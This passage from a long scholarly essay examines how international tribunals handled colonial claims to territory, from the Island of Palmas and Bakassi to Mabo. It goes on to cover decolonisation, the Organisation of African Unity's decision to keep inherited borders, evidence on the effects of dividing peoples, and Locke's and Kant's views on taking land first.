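In the Island of Palmas arbitration of 1928, Max Huber first applied the law of the time to the act that supposedly created Spain's right. He was willing to assume, in America's favour, that in 1526 merely seeing land made it Spanish. He then asked whether Spain had maintained that right as the law changed. By the nineteenth century, states required an occupation to be effective, and the Americans could point to almost no act of Spanish government on Palmas, so Spain had no sovereignty there to cede in 1898. The American claim also failed if discovery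 had given Spain only an inchoate, or incomplete, title, because Spain had to complete such a title within a reasonable time and had left it for 372 years.

The Dutch had done somewhat more. From 1677 their East India Company made contracts with princes on Sangi, a larger island, who counted Palmas among their lands. In the 1890s Dutch officials listed 88 taxpayers on Palmas at one florin each and gave the island's headman a coat of arms, and a Dutch warship called twice in 1898. The evidence for the eighteenth century had long gaps, but Huber excused them because nobody could expect frequent acts of government on a small and distant island. He found it sufficient that the Dutch had acted openly, without protest from Spain, for long enough before 1898 that Spain could have found out.

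Huber defended the second step with an argument close to the thinking behind Article 35 of the Berlin Act. He argued that a sovereign may keep other states out of its territory, but in return must protect their rights and nationals there, which it cannot do if it is absent. He applied this principle to territory in general, not only to the African coast. But he held that the Dutch had no duty to announce their authority over Sangi, because the powers had adopted the Act's notification rule only for Africa.

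By Huber's standard, Britain was right in 1887 to reject Portugal's claim to a belt of land it did not govern, and Salisbury was wrong to rely on British explorers. But Huber accepted that neighbouring states could fix limits by agreement, even in the interior of a scarcely explored continent, and that each could then keep the other out. Most colonial borders in Africa rested on such agreements, so his standard did little to threaten them between the powers that had signed.

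The American jurist Philip Jessup objected in the same year that Huber's second step would require every state to keep checking whether a change in the law meant it had to acquire its own territory again. His objection is fair, given how Huber worded the principle. In practice, the states most at risk from this step have been those that neglected a place while a rival governed it. A harsh colonial government could easily pass Huber's test, since taxes and police are good evidence of authority.

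### Less occupation for emptier places

Clipperton is an uninhabited coral atoll in the Pacific, roughly a thousand kilometres from Mexico. On 17 November 1858 a French naval lieutenant drew up a declaration of French sovereignty aboard a merchant ship about half a mile offshore. Some of the crew managed to land but left no sign of it. The lieutenant reported the act to the French consulate in Honolulu, which told the Hawaiian government, and a local newspaper printed the declaration. France then did very little about the island before 1897, when Mexico sent a gunboat and raised its own flag.

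France and Mexico asked the king of Italy, Victor Emmanuel III, to arbitrate, and in January 1931 he decided for France. He accepted that taking possession of territory normally means setting up an organisation that can enforce the state's laws. But he held that occupation of an uninhabited place is complete at once if the place is entirely at the state's disposal from the moment the state arrives. Mexico had argued that France failed to notify the other powers. He answered that the Berlin Act did not apply, much as Huber had, and that publication in Honolulu had made the claim public enough.

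The Clipperton award is hard to reconcile with Huber's demand for continuous authority. France kept Clipperton after decades of near-total neglect, even though Spain had lost Palmas through neglect. The king reasoned that France had never meant to abandon the island. A better explanation is that Clipperton had no inhabitants to govern and no rival had governed it in the meantime, whereas Palmas was inhabited and the Dutch collected taxes there.

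The Permanent Court of International Justice, the League of Nations' court, considered a much larger territory after Norway announced in July 1931 that it had occupied part of eastern Greenland. Denmark's colonies were on the west coast, and Norway argued that the east belonged to nobody. Roque (2025) quotes the passage of the 1933 judgment that sets out Denmark's reply. Denmark based its title on "peaceful and continuous display of authority", a phrase borrowed from the Palmas award, rather than on any particular act of occupation. It also said it had inherited the rights that the king of Denmark and Norway held over Greenland until 1814.

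The judges looked for an intention to act as sovereign and some actual exercise of authority. Denmark could show laws, a trade monopoly, concessions covering the east coast and treaties in which other states had accepted special terms for Greenland. This was little for so large an area, but the judges observed that earlier tribunals had often accepted very little exercise of authority when the other side had no better claim, especially in thinly populated country. No other state had claimed Greenland before 1931. Norway's foreign minister had told Denmark in 1919 that his government would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim, and the judges held that his statement bound Norway.

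The judgment mentions the people of Greenland mainly when discussing the disappearance of the medieval Norse settlements. These had died out by about 1500, possibly after Inuit attacks, and Norway argued that the old royal title had lapsed with them. The judges replied that conquest ends sovereignty only in a war between two states, so a massacre of settlers by the "aboriginal population" could not end it. Under this reasoning, the original inhabitants could not defeat a colonial title even by driving the settlers out, although a rival state could do so by governing the land.

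### Western Sahara and inhabited land

In 1974 the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the League court's successor, whether Western Sahara had been terra nullius when Spain colonised it in the 1880s. The judges answered unanimously in 1975 that it had not. *Separate Opinion of Judge Yusuf* (2025) quotes their finding that states of the time did not regard land as terra nullius if its inhabitants were "tribes or peoples having a social and political organization". A colonial power generally acquired sovereignty over such land by agreement with local rulers. Spain's own conduct supported this. Judge Dillard repeated a remark from the hearings that "you do not protect a terra nullius", and in 1884 Spain had announced that it was taking the Río de Oro under its protection on the basis of agreements with the chiefs there.

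In effect the judges rejected Westlake's view that "uncivilised" peoples had no sovereignty to transfer, at least as a description of what governments did. Their opinion gave the inhabitants only limited help, because it denied colonial powers title by occupation but still let them claim title through cession by treaty. The judges also declined to say what legal force the agreements with chiefs had or whether Spain's title had been lawful, because the General Assembly had not asked.

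In *Separate opinion of Judge Al-Khasawneh*, written in a case that depended on a single treaty, Al-Khasawneh (2002) pointed out that if agreements are the source of title, each one must be examined separately. Some may have transferred sovereignty, while others may have left it with the local ruler under British, French or Spanish protection. The only way to tell is to read the agreement and see how the parties behaved afterwards.

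### Who gave Britain the right to give away Bakassi?

On 10 September 1884, two months before the Berlin Conference opened, the Kings and Chiefs of Old Calabar signed a treaty of protection with the British consul, Edward Hewett. On 11 March 1913, Britain signed a boundary agreement with Germany that placed the Bakassi peninsula on the German side. Cameroon later claimed Bakassi under the 1913 agreement. Nigeria replied that Britain could not give away land it had only promised to protect.

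Nigeria had good evidence that Bakassi belonged to Old Calabar. *Dissenting opinion of Judge Koroma* (Koroma, 2002) cites Hewett, who described Old Calabar and its dependencies as reaching the River Rumby, beyond the peninsula. Another consul gave a similar account in 1890. The towns of Old Calabar each had a king or chief, and a society called Ekpe kept order and administered justice, so the territory was plainly not terra nullius by the 1975 test.

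The International Court of Justice decided for Cameroon in October 2002, by thirteen votes to three. It based its view of Britain's 1884 treaty with the chiefs of Old Calabar on Huber's Palmas award. Huber had written that contracts with "native princes" were not treaties in international law, though the law had to take them into account as facts. He described such a contract as "not an agreement between equals" but a way of organising a colony internally. The judges concluded that the 1884 treaty had not created a protectorate between two states. Britain had regarded itself from the start as administering Old Calabar as well as protecting it, and when the chiefs sent a delegation to London in 1913 to discuss land tenure, the judges took this as a sign of indirect rule. They held that Britain could, under the law of that time, settle the boundary with Germany without the chiefs' consent.

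The judges conceded that this way of acquiring territory "does not reflect current international law", but said intertemporal law required them to give effect to it. They also relied on Nigeria's later behaviour. Around independence in 1960, and for decades afterwards, Nigerian officials had treated Bakassi as part of Cameroon.

Koroma thought the majority had recognised a political reality and ignored the treaty. On his reading, the chiefs had given up some control over their foreign relations but kept their land, and they had not authorised Britain to act in their name. Nor can a government release itself from a treaty by deciding that it means something else. This is the strongest objection to the judgment, because Britain's opinion of its own role was poor evidence of what the chiefs had agreed to.

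Al-Khasawneh voted with the majority but rejected most of its reasoning. He called Huber "clearly wrong" for treating weakness as a lack of legal status. Old Calabar's rulers were weaker than Britain, which was why they wanted protection, but they could still make a binding agreement. Europe had protected principalities too, and nobody thought the protecting power could cede them. In 1894 an English court had treated the sultan of Johore, a ruler under British protection, as a sovereign who could not be sued. Al-Khasawneh also cited Granville's distinction between protection and annexation. He doubted that practice arising from the Berlin Conference could bind an African party, since no African state had helped to form it.

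His most telling comparison was with Somalia. Britain signed treaties of protection with Somali tribes in the 1880s and in 1897 ceded some of their grazing land to Ethiopia. When members of the House of Commons raised the matter in the 1950s, the colonial secretary regretted the cession but said it was impossible to undo, and one member answered that Britain had given away land it did not possess.

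Al-Khasawneh still found for Cameroon because Nigeria had accepted Cameroon's sovereignty over Bakassi, and also because the chiefs had not protested in 1913. He thought the judges should have relied only on Nigeria's acceptance. Cameroon would then have won Bakassi without a ruling that a protecting power could give away the land of the people it protected.

The International Court of Justice asked Nigeria to withdraw its officials and forces and noted Cameroon's promise to protect the Nigerians living there. In a statement carried by Citizenship Rights in Africa, a Nigerian minister complained that the judges had disregarded the "inalienable rights" of Old Calabar's people to their ancestral homes. Nigeria nonetheless agreed in 2006 to leave and completed the handover in August 2008.

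### Land without sovereignty in Australia

Inhabitants have had more success when they claimed their land without disputing who governed it. Queensland annexed the Murray Islands, in the strait between Australia and New Guinea, in 1879. Eddie Mabo and four other Meriam people, whose families had gardened and fished there for generations, went to court in 1982 to establish that the land was still theirs. The High Court of Australia agreed in June 1992, by six votes to one.

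Australian law had long assumed that when the Crown acquired sovereignty over a territory, it also became the owner of all the land, as if nobody had owned it before. Justice Brennan, who wrote the leading judgment, distinguished sovereignty from ownership. He held that sovereignty gave the Crown a "radical title", an ultimate power to grant land to others or take it for public use, but did not by itself cancel the rights of the people already there. Those rights, which the judges called native title, survived if a community had kept its traditional connection with the land and no government had validly extinguished them, for instance by selling the land to a settler.

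Brennan drew on the Western Sahara opinion and quoted Judge Ammoun's separate opinion in that case. Ammoun had endorsed an African lawyer's argument that people belong to the land where their ancestors are buried, so outsiders cannot treat it as ownerless. This criticism, made with the Berlin Conference in mind, helped change Australian property law.

But Brennan would not consider whether Britain had been entitled to claim Australia. He held that a state's acquisition of new territory is an act of state, which that state's own courts cannot question. The judges therefore rejected the idea that Australia had been unowned but left in place the sovereignty that Britain had acquired on that basis. A narrow majority also held that the common law generally gave no right to compensation where a government had extinguished native title by granting the land to somebody else, as had happened across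 much of settled Australia before the court recognised native title.

### Three islands off Gabon

The islands of Mbanié, Cocotiers and Conga lie in Corisco Bay, about ten nautical miles from Gabon. The largest covers 0.07 square kilometres at high tide, and none has ever had a permanent population. Gabon and Equatorial Guinea wanted them because islands can shift a maritime boundary, and the waters may contain oil and gas. According to allAfrica's *ICJ Backs Equatorial Guinea in Gabon Islands Dispute*, Gabonese troops evicted Equatorial Guinean soldiers from Mbanié in 1972, and Gabon controlled the islands from then on.

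Gabon and Equatorial Guinea asked the International Court of Justice to decide which of the titles they relied on had legal force, not to draw a boundary. The Court's *Summary of the Judgment of 19 May 2025* (2025) explains why Gabon's main document failed. It was a convention that Gabon said the two presidents had signed at Bata in 1974, but Gabon could produce only copies. The judges found, by fourteen votes to one, that the document was not a binding treaty, mainly because the two countries had negotiated over the same questions from 1979 to 2003 without either mentioning it.

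Equatorial Guinea claimed the islands as Spain's successor. No treaty had given them to Spain, so the judges asked whether Spain had shown authority there continuously and without challenge. They began with Spain's declaration over Corisco Island in 1843 and its annexation of Corisco and its "dependencies" in 1846. Neither document mentions the three islands, but in 1886 and 1887 France described Mbanié as a dependency of Corisco. France did not object to Spain's activities there after 1900, and in 1962 newly independent Gabon agreed not to work on Cocotiers without Spanish permission. By thirteen votes to two, the judges held that Spain had title when Equatorial Guinea became independent in 1968, and that the new state had inherited it. Gabon's control of the islands since 1972 did not change this.

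The evidence of Spanish occupation was much stronger on the mainland, but it produced no title there. France and Spain had drawn a land boundary by treaty in 1900. Spain then ran schools and courts, took censuses and enforced criminal law in several places on the French side. But France protested and never formally approved a change to the line, so the judges unanimously kept to the treaty. By contrast, Spain's slight authority over three empty islands produced a title because France accepted it.

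Judge Yusuf, a Somali and a former president of the court, agreed with the result but objected to the reasoning about the islands. He argued that the Spanish papers show that Spain claimed Corisco, but not that it governed there. In 1843 a Spanish commander had named a local man, Boncoro, chief of the island's southern point for his loyalty to Spain, and three years later Boncoro's supposed successor signed the annexation. Yusuf also asked two questions that the judges did not answer: if Spain gained title by long possession, which earlier sovereign did it displace, and if there was none, did the judges think the islands were terra nullius?

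Yusuf's alternative is less convincing. He would have relied on the 1900 treaty alone, but both governments had told the judges that it was not the source of title to the islands. He also traced title by long possession to Article 35 of the Berlin Act, although that article does not mention the passage of time. Judge Xue, one of the two dissenters on the islands, made the simpler objection that colonial papers that never named the islands did not prove they belonged with Corisco.

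Gabon's president acknowledged the ruling two days later, according to APA News' *Gabon dispute ICJ awards islands to Equatorial Guinea*. The two countries still have to settle their maritime boundary.

### Did the courts correct colonial claims or confirm them?

The harshest judicial criticism of the Berlin Conference came from Judge Ammoun of the International Court of Justice in 1971, in a case about South Africa's refusal to give up South West Africa. He called the conference a "monstrous blunder" and said it was a flagrant injustice to treat Africa south of the Sahara as terra nullius when flourishing states and empires had grown up there. His historical account needs correcting, because the court found in 1975 that states had not generally treated inhabited land as terra nullius.

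His complaint applies more strongly to the treatment of the treaties. Under the 2002 judgment, the rulers of Old Calabar had enough standing to sign a document that helped Britain acquire their territory, but not enough to hold Britain to its promise of protection. Governments in the 1880s had been selective about African sovereignty in the same way.

Other decisions support the view that courts have mostly confirmed colonial claims. In 1999, in a case between Botswana and Namibia over an island in the Chobe River, Namibia relied partly on the Masubia people's long use of the island. The judges found no proof that the Masubia had used it on behalf of any state authority. Yusuf takes this to mean that African "tribes" could not exercise state functions. The finding was narrower, but it did mean that generations of use by the inhabitants could not support a claim unless they had acted for a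 government. In 2013 the judges treated a French governor's 1927 order as the legal title to a border between Burkina Faso and Niger. Xue observes that judges settle boundaries between African states solely on the basis of treaties between colonial powers and those powers' conduct.

Defenders of the courts can reply that judges decide the questions governments put to them. Benin and Niger both asked for French colonial law to govern their dispute, and Botswana and Namibia agreed that a state can gain territory by long possession. Yusuf answers that lawyers from Western countries, or trained in Western legal systems, usually draft such arguments, but the governments still chose to use them. In 1986, judges deciding the border between Burkina Faso and Mali said they were using colonial law only as evidence of where the colonial boundary had run. Using it this way would avoid endorsing the law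 itself, though Yusuf thinks later judgments have blurred the distinction.

Courts have also made some corrections. In 1971 the International Court of Justice advised that South Africa's presence in South West Africa was illegal and that it had to leave. The Western Sahara opinion rejected the argument that land inhabited by organised peoples was ownerless, and the Meriam people recovered legal rights to their land. Palmas was a different kind of correction. Huber refused to let a sighting in 1526 outweigh two centuries of Dutch contact, but his ruling favoured one colonial power over the successor of another.

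In disputes between states, courts have confirmed colonial titles much more often than they have rejected them. Judges have often corrected the reasons for a title without taking the territory away from the state that held or inherited it. This is partly because only states can be parties to a dispute before the International Court of Justice, so the Kings and Chiefs of Old Calabar could appear in 2002 only as part of Nigeria's argument. The Meriam people could sue in their own name in Australia, but the judges refused to examine how Australia had acquired sovereignty over them.

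## How independence ended colonial rule and kept its borders

Cameroon won the Bakassi case in 2002 on the basis of a border that Germany and Britain had agreed on in 1913, though by then Germany had been gone from the area for 86 years and Britain for about 40. A colonial claim had combined a right to govern the people of a territory with a border around them. Africans contested the right to govern from the beginning, and the European powers had given up nearly all of it by 1980, but African governments chose to keep the borders.

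### Armed resistance

Most Africans first encountered the claims of the 1880s when officials arrived to collect taxes and demand labour, and many fought back. In July 1905 villagers in the Matumbi hills of German East Africa pulled up the cotton the administration was forcing them to grow. A spirit medium, Kinjikitile Ngwale, had been giving out water (*maji* in Swahili) that he said would protect fighters from bullets. His promise helped unite some twenty peoples, many of whom had never fought on the same side, and the Maji Maji rising spread across most of the colony's south.

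The water did not protect the rebels from machine guns, and the famine that the Germans caused ended the rising. About fifteen Europeans and several hundred of their African soldiers died. The German authorities put African deaths at 75,000, though some later historians estimate as many as 300,000.

Germany kept its colony after the rising, but people in the territory remembered the rising. In 1956 Julius Nyerere, who led the independence movement there, told a United Nations committee that the rebels "did not believe in the white man's right to govern". He was arguing for independence at the time, and many of the rebels may have thought more about cotton than about sovereignty. Even so, they clearly did not consent to German rule.

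Ethiopia's army defeated Italy at Adwa in March 1896, and Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October. European governments then negotiated borders with Emperor Menelik II much as they did with each other, and he used his new standing to secure Somali lands for Ethiopia.

### Self-determination and the cost of staying

*Self-determination* is the right of a people to decide its own political status. In August 1941 Churchill, by then Britain's prime minister, and President Franklin Roosevelt promised to respect all peoples' right to choose their government. A month later Churchill told the House of Commons that they had mainly been thinking of the countries under Nazi rule. The United Nations Charter of 1945 named self-determination as a principle but did not require any colonial power to give up its colonies.

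The General Assembly went much further in resolution 1514, which it adopted on 14 December 1960 by 89 votes to none. Nine states abstained, including Britain, France, Belgium, Portugal, Spain and the United States. The Assembly declared that all peoples had a right to self-determination, and that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence. The League of Nations had justified its mandates by citing such a lack of preparation.

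Resolution 1514 came too late to explain most of the colonial powers' withdrawals. When the UN General Assembly adopted it in December 1960, seventeen African colonies had already become independent that year. The resolution is better evidence of how reluctant governments had become to defend colonial rule in public, since no colonial power voted against it.

Colonies had become expensive to keep. In 1957 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, asked officials for something like a profit and loss account for each colony, and they answered that the economic arguments for keeping and leaving them were roughly balanced. France sent more than 400,000 soldiers to Algeria, and the war there brought down the French constitution in 1958. Belgium had expected to govern the Congo for decades more, but after riots in the capital in January 1959 it agreed within about a year to leave. Portugal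 held on longest, fighting in Angola, Guinea and Mozambique until 1974, when army officers tired of the wars overthrew its government. Historians disagree about how much weight to give African nationalism, money and pressure from the United States and the Soviet Union, but these were hard to separate because African opposition made the colonies expensive to hold.

| Territory | First lasting European claim | Independence | Years |
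|---|---|---|---|
| Congo | 1885, Leopold II | June 1960 | 75 |
| Tanganyika | February 1885, Germany | December 1961 | 76 |
| Southern Rhodesia (Zimbabwe) | September 1890, British South Africa Company | April 1980 | 89 |

Someone born when the Germans arrived in Tanganyika could have lived to see the British leave. In the earlier example, a claimant that occupied territory in year 23 recovered its cost of 100 only because it kept the territory forever. If it loses the territory after 75 years, the income is worth only about 78 (100 × (1 − *e*^(−0.02 × 75))). Claimants who had foreseen this would have had less reason to hurry.

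Southern Rhodesia also shows that effective control was no longer enough for a valid claim. Its white minority government declared independence from Britain in November 1965. It had an army, courts and police throughout the territory, and would have met the standard of Article 35 of the Berlin Act far more easily than most claimants of the 1880s. No government formally recognised it, because the majority of the territory's people had no say in who governed them.

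### The Cairo resolution

In July 1964 the leaders of Africa's independent states met in Cairo as the assembly of the Organization of African Unity, which they had founded the year before. They condemned Portugal for denying its African subjects self-determination and demanded "one man, one vote" in Southern Rhodesia (*Resolutions Adopted by the First Ordinary Session of the Assembly*, 1964). They also pledged "to respect the frontiers existing on their achievement of national independence" (quoted in Ayissi, *The Politics of Frozen State Borders*).

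The preamble to the Organisation of African Unity's *AHG/Res. 16(I) Border Disputes Among African States* (1964) does not argue that the frontiers were fair. It describes border problems as a "grave and permanent factor of dissention", warns of outside manoeuvres to divide African states, and calls the borders at independence "a tangible reality". Algeria and Morocco had already fought over their border in October 1963. In February 1964, according to a resolution of the Organization of African Unity (1964), its ministers heard Ethiopian and Somali delegates describe clashes between their countries.

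Somalia and Morocco were the only states that refused to accept the inherited borders, and they did so for different reasons (Michalopoulos and Papaioannou, 2011, *The Long-Run Effects of the Scramble for Africa*). Somalia based its case on what the people living there wanted. Britain, France, Italy and Ethiopia had divided the Somalis among themselves, and the five-pointed star on Somalia's flag stands for the five parts. In 1962 a British commission found that most people in the Somali districts of Kenya wanted to join Somalia, but Britain left the districts in Kenya. Years of guerrilla war followed there, and in 1977 Somalia invaded the Ogaden, the Somali region of Ethiopia, and lost.

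Morocco argued from history, much as Portugal had in the 1880s. It claimed Mauritania and part of Algeria because their inhabitants had once owed allegiance to its sultans. Ferhat Abbas, head of Algeria's government in exile, had secretly promised in 1961 to negotiate the border after independence, but the new Algerian government would not give up land that its people had just fought France to free. Morocco later recognised Mauritania and accepted the border with Algeria.

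### Why governments that condemned Berlin kept its lines

According to Michalopoulos and Papaioannou, the leaders kept the colonial borders because they believed that industry and nation-building would make ethnic divisions matter less, and because they feared that moving borders would threaten their own positions. The departing Europeans did not press for changes either, since they wanted to keep their business arrangements.

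The leaders also had better reasons to keep the colonial borders. So many peoples lived on both sides of a border that conceding one claim would have invited dozens more, and small countries had the most to lose. At Cairo the leaders also sought a United Nations guarantee for the territory of Basutoland, Bechuanaland and Swaziland, three British possessions next to South Africa that were about to become independent. They could hardly have asked South Africa to respect those borders while reopening their own. Ghana had proposed a union government for the whole continent, which would have made the borders matter much less, but the assembly sent the proposal to committees for study.

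The new African governments accepted each other's borders for much the same reason that the colonial powers had respected each other's colonies. Both held land under doubtful titles and protected themselves by not questioning their neighbours' titles. Unlike the colonial powers, the African governments, whatever their faults, were not foreign to the people they ruled.

The Kenyan legal scholar Makau Mutua made the moral case against the rule in *Why Redraw the Map of Africa* (1995). He argued that independence had handed power to the colonial state rather than to the peoples whose sovereignty Europeans had taken. In his view, the new states lacked moral legitimacy because nobody had asked those peoples whether they wanted to live together. He traced much of the states' later repression and collapse to this lack of legitimacy. He wanted Africans to redraw the map, guided by precolonial political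 communities and the consent of the people living there now.

Mutua is right that independence gave most Africans no choice of state, and the few exceptions were limited. In 1956 voters in British Togoland could choose to join the future Ghana or remain under trusteeship. A majority chose Ghana, though the Ewe districts in the south voted against it. In 1961 voters in the British Cameroons could choose to join Nigeria or Cameroon, but not to form a state of their own.

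His remedy is harder to defend, because consent has shifted since independence. In Afrobarometer surveys of about 99,000 people in 26 African countries between 2005 and 2015, 47 per cent felt attached only or mostly to their nation, 13 per cent only or mostly to their ethnic group, and 40 per cent equally to both. Some respondents may have given the answer they thought proper. Even so, redrawing borders around older communities would take many Africans out of countries they now regard as their own.

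Nyerere had proposed the Cairo resolution, but he did not treat its rule as absolute. In 1968 he recognised Biafra, a region trying to leave Nigeria after massacres of its people. He argued that a state exists to protect its citizens. Only four other governments recognised Biafra, and Nigeria retook it by force in 1970.

### Burkina Faso and Mali

*Uti possidetis*, Latin for "as you possess", is the rule that a new state keeps the boundaries its territory had at independence. Spanish American republics first used it in the nineteenth century. A chamber of the International Court of Justice applied it to Africa in *Frontier Dispute* (1986), a case between Burkina Faso and Mali, which had both been part of French West Africa. The two states had agreed on most of their frontier but not on a strip around the Béli, a seasonal watercourse. They asked the chamber in 1983 to decide where the line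 ran, fought a short war over the strip in December 1985, and then withdrew their troops while the case continued.

The International Court of Justice held that uti possidetis was a general principle that applied wherever a colony became independent. The court said its purpose was to keep new states from being endangered by "fratricidal struggles" over their frontiers. The principle fixed a territory's borders as they stood on the day of independence. If the colonial power had drawn a line between two of its own districts, as France had here, that line became an international frontier.

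Legal boundaries took priority over evidence of who had actually governed a place. If colonial officials had governed according to the legal boundary, their acts confirmed it. If one state governed land that legally belonged to another, the legal boundary prevailed. Evidence of actual government could decide the matter only where no legal boundary existed, or help to interpret one that was unclear. This reversed the principle behind effective occupation, because legal documents now outweighed control on the ground.

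The judges acknowledged that their rule appeared to conflict with self-determination. They answered that Africans had won their independence through great sacrifice and that keeping the existing borders was often the wisest way to protect it. This argument from stability is weakest where the people inside a border are already at war. It worked in this case, where the judges divided the strip into two roughly equal parts and both governments accepted the result.

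Judge Yusuf, in an opinion for the International Court of Justice (2013), objected to treating the Cairo pledge and uti possidetis as the same. In the Cairo resolution, governments promised to respect existing borders, and the African Union, the successor organisation, later wrote that promise into its founding treaty. Uti possidetis is a method for determining where a disputed border ran. A government can keep the Cairo promise while disputing in good faith where its border runs, and many have. The foreword to *Delimitation and Demarcation of Boundaries in Africa*, a handbook for officials, calls borders a recurrent source of conflict since independence.

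### Eritrea, South Sudan and Somaliland

Eritrea argued that its independence from Ethiopia respected the rule of keeping colonial borders. It had been an Italian colony, with borders that Italy and Ethiopia had fixed by treaty. The United Nations joined it to Ethiopia as a self-governing unit in 1952, and Ethiopia annexed it in 1962. The Eritreans won their independence war after thirty years, and in 1993 more than 99 per cent of voters chose independence within the old colonial borders. The two countries agreed to keep the colonial border but disagreed about where it ran. In 1998 they went to war over the border village of Badme, and the fighting killed tens of thousands of people before it ended in 2000.

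South Sudan is a clearer exception, because Britain and Egypt had governed it as part of a single Sudan. Its independence in July 2011 therefore changed a border that the Cairo pledge protected. The change was acceptable because Sudan's government had agreed to it in a 2005 peace settlement, after a war that had killed about two million people. Nearly 99 per cent of southern voters then chose to leave. The two sides still started from a colonial line, the provincial boundary as it stood when Sudan became independent on 1 January 1956.

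Somaliland has a stronger formal case for independence than South Sudan. It was a British protectorate, became independent on 26 June 1960, and five days later joined the former Italian colony to form Somalia. In the late 1980s Somalia's government bombed Somaliland's main city, Hargeisa, and killed tens of thousands of Somaliland's people. Somaliland declared independence again in May 1991, claiming only the former protectorate's borders, and has governed itself ever since, with its own currency, army and elections. An African Union mission in 2005 found its case unusual enough to treat separately from other secessions, but Somalia has never agreed to the separation, and other African governments fear encouraging their own separatists.

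For more than 34 years, no member of the United Nations recognised Somaliland. *'The thanks of six million Somaliland Muslims'* (Eichner, 2026) describes Israel as the first to do so. The two governments recognised each other on 26 December 2025, and the Israeli ambassador presented his credentials in Hargeisa in late October 2026, according to *Somaliland:Israel Presents Credentials to Somaliland and Begins Building Its New Embassy* (Somaliland Sun, 2026). That month, *Somaliland Explained 2026* (The Rio Times, 2026) still described Somaliland as seeking recognition and named only Israel as having granted it.

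Unlike Somaliland, Leopold's Association won recognition before it could govern. Somaliland's claim is weaker in the east, where many people around the town of Las Anod want to belong to Somalia. In 2023 local forces there drove out Somaliland's army. If Somaliland insists on all of the old protectorate, it is asking those people to accept a colonial border they reject.

### What dividing a people did

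Michalopoulos and Papaioannou (2016) is the best-known attempt to measure the harm. They laid modern borders over a 1959 map by the anthropologist George Peter Murdock, which shows roughly where each African people lived around the time of colonisation. They counted a people as divided if at least 10 per cent of its homeland lay in a second country. By that test, borders divided 229 of 825 peoples, or 28 per cent. They then mapped more than 64,000 violent incidents from 1997 to 2013 and compared divided with undivided homelands in the same country, allowing for factors such as population, distance from the capital, malaria, diamonds and oil.

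Divided homelands had about 57 per cent more violent incidents than undivided ones, a difference that the American Economic Association's *Are colonial-era borders drawn by Europeans holding Africa back?* (2016) compares with the effect of having oil. They were also 7 to 8 percentage points more likely to have any violence. The result held when the researchers looked only at homelands near a border, so remoteness alone cannot explain it.

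In Senegal, for example, two divided peoples, the Diola and the Banyun, live in the southern region of Casamance, which The Gambia almost cuts off from the rest of the country. Their areas contain 6 per cent of Senegal's population but had 42 per cent of its violent incidents and about 74 per cent of the deaths.

The type of violence suggests how division leads to conflict. In divided homelands, troops from neighbouring countries intervened more often and rebels fought the government more often, but riots and fighting between non-state groups were no more common. Governments were also about 9 percentage points more likely to discriminate against divided peoples. A government may distrust citizens who have relatives across the border, and those citizens can find shelter and weapons there if they rebel.

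In Afrobarometer surveys, people from ethnic groups divided by a border reported slightly weaker ethnic loyalty than others. Allowing for education, wealth and other differences, 37.6 per cent of them reported no ethnic attachment alongside their nationality, against 34.8 per cent of others. The gap is about as large as that between people who finished primary school and people with further education after secondary school. One likely reason is that borders weakened chiefs by cutting them off from their land, subjects and revenue. When Europeans divided the Adamawa emirate, its ruler was left with two-thirds of his subjects on the other side of the border. People from divided groups do report weaker traditional leaders, although this accounts for only part of the difference in attachment.

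How each colonial power governed also affected chiefs. In *The Long-Term Effects of British and French Colonization in Africa*, Gueyap Kounga (2026) compares people living near the old British–French line inside Cameroon. Those on the British side are 22 to 26 percentage points more likely to trust traditional leaders, perhaps because Britain ruled through chiefs while France used them to collect taxes and round up labour. Some interviews took place after conflict broke out in the English-speaking regions in 2016, which may have affected the answers.

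### If the borders were not random

These comparisons assume that Europeans divided peoples almost by accident. If Europeans drew borders without knowing who lived where, divided and undivided peoples should have been alike beforehand, and later differences must come from the border. Michalopoulos and Papaioannou checked whether the two groups had been alike and found them similar in nearly everything they could measure, except that divided peoples had larger homelands and more lakes.

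Paine and colleagues found that governments often followed the edges of African states, which weakens that assumption because it means peoples without a central government were more likely to be divided. They also argue that Murdock's map is a poor guide to where precolonial states lay, so a check based on it could miss the pattern. They advise researchers to examine the history of each border before treating it as random, though they do not claim that any particular study is wrong.

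This could bias the results in either direction. Peoples without a state may have been easier for later governments to mistreat, in which case some of the 57 per cent comes from their earlier weakness. But former African kingdoms have often been drawn into civil wars. If those kingdoms mostly escaped division, the undivided group includes some especially violent places, and the true effect of division would be larger than the estimate. The survey result has a similar problem, since chiefs in divided groups may have been weaker before any European arrived. The researchers who analysed the surveys looked for signs of this and found none. The evidence on foreign intervention is harder to attribute to earlier weakness, because a neighbour's army can exploit a divided people only if a border runs between them.

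Paine and colleagues doubt that more careful lines would have avoided the harm. Precolonial states covered too little of the continent to be the basis for most colonies, and people moved and mixed so much that any fixed border would have divided some group. They think scholars have paid too little attention to the opposite problem of forcing peoples with no shared political history into one country, which political scientists call suffocation. Comparing divided and undivided peoples within the same country cannot reveal that harm, because both had to live in the state Europeans had created.

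## Whether taking first, or the passage of time, can justify a claim

Rival powers, judges and African presidents had reasons to accept colonial borders, including the fear of war and the trouble of renegotiating old agreements. Those reasons do not show that anyone had a moral right to take the land. A defender of the original claims must argue either that whoever first takes an unowned thing may keep it, or that a wrongful taking can become rightful as circumstances change.

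### Locke's argument and its premises

Locke, in *Second Treatise* (1689), held that God gave the earth to mankind in common, and saw that this made it hard to explain how one person could own a piece of it. His answer was that people own their bodies and their work. Someone who gathers acorns or ploughs a field mixes that work with it and so makes it their own, at least if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Philosophers call this condition the Lockean proviso. Applied to land, the argument runs:

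1. Nobody owned the land.
2. The taker put it to use.
3. The taking left others no worse off.
4. So the taker owns the land, and everyone else must respect that.

Africans already owned land that Europeans claimed. Locke gave colonists an excuse, because he thought land that people only hunted over lay waste. He argued that a settler who fenced and farmed ten acres of it in effect gave ninety acres to mankind, since the ten would yield as much as a hundred left wild. But by his own test of labour, Africans who had cleared and planted fields owned them, including fields they were resting between crops. In his decree of 1891, Leopold treated much land of this kind as "vacant", as well as forests where villagers hunted.

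Immanuel Kant rejected Locke's excuse. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he wrote that settlers could take the land of herders and hunters only by contract, and only if the contract did not exploit the inhabitants' ignorance of what they were ceding. One of his examples was the Khoikhoi of southern Africa, the wider group to which the Nama belong. Umtasa's grant, which covered tramways and banking, would clearly fail his test. Kant published the book 88 years before the Berlin Act, so one can condemn such treaties without applying the morals of a later age.

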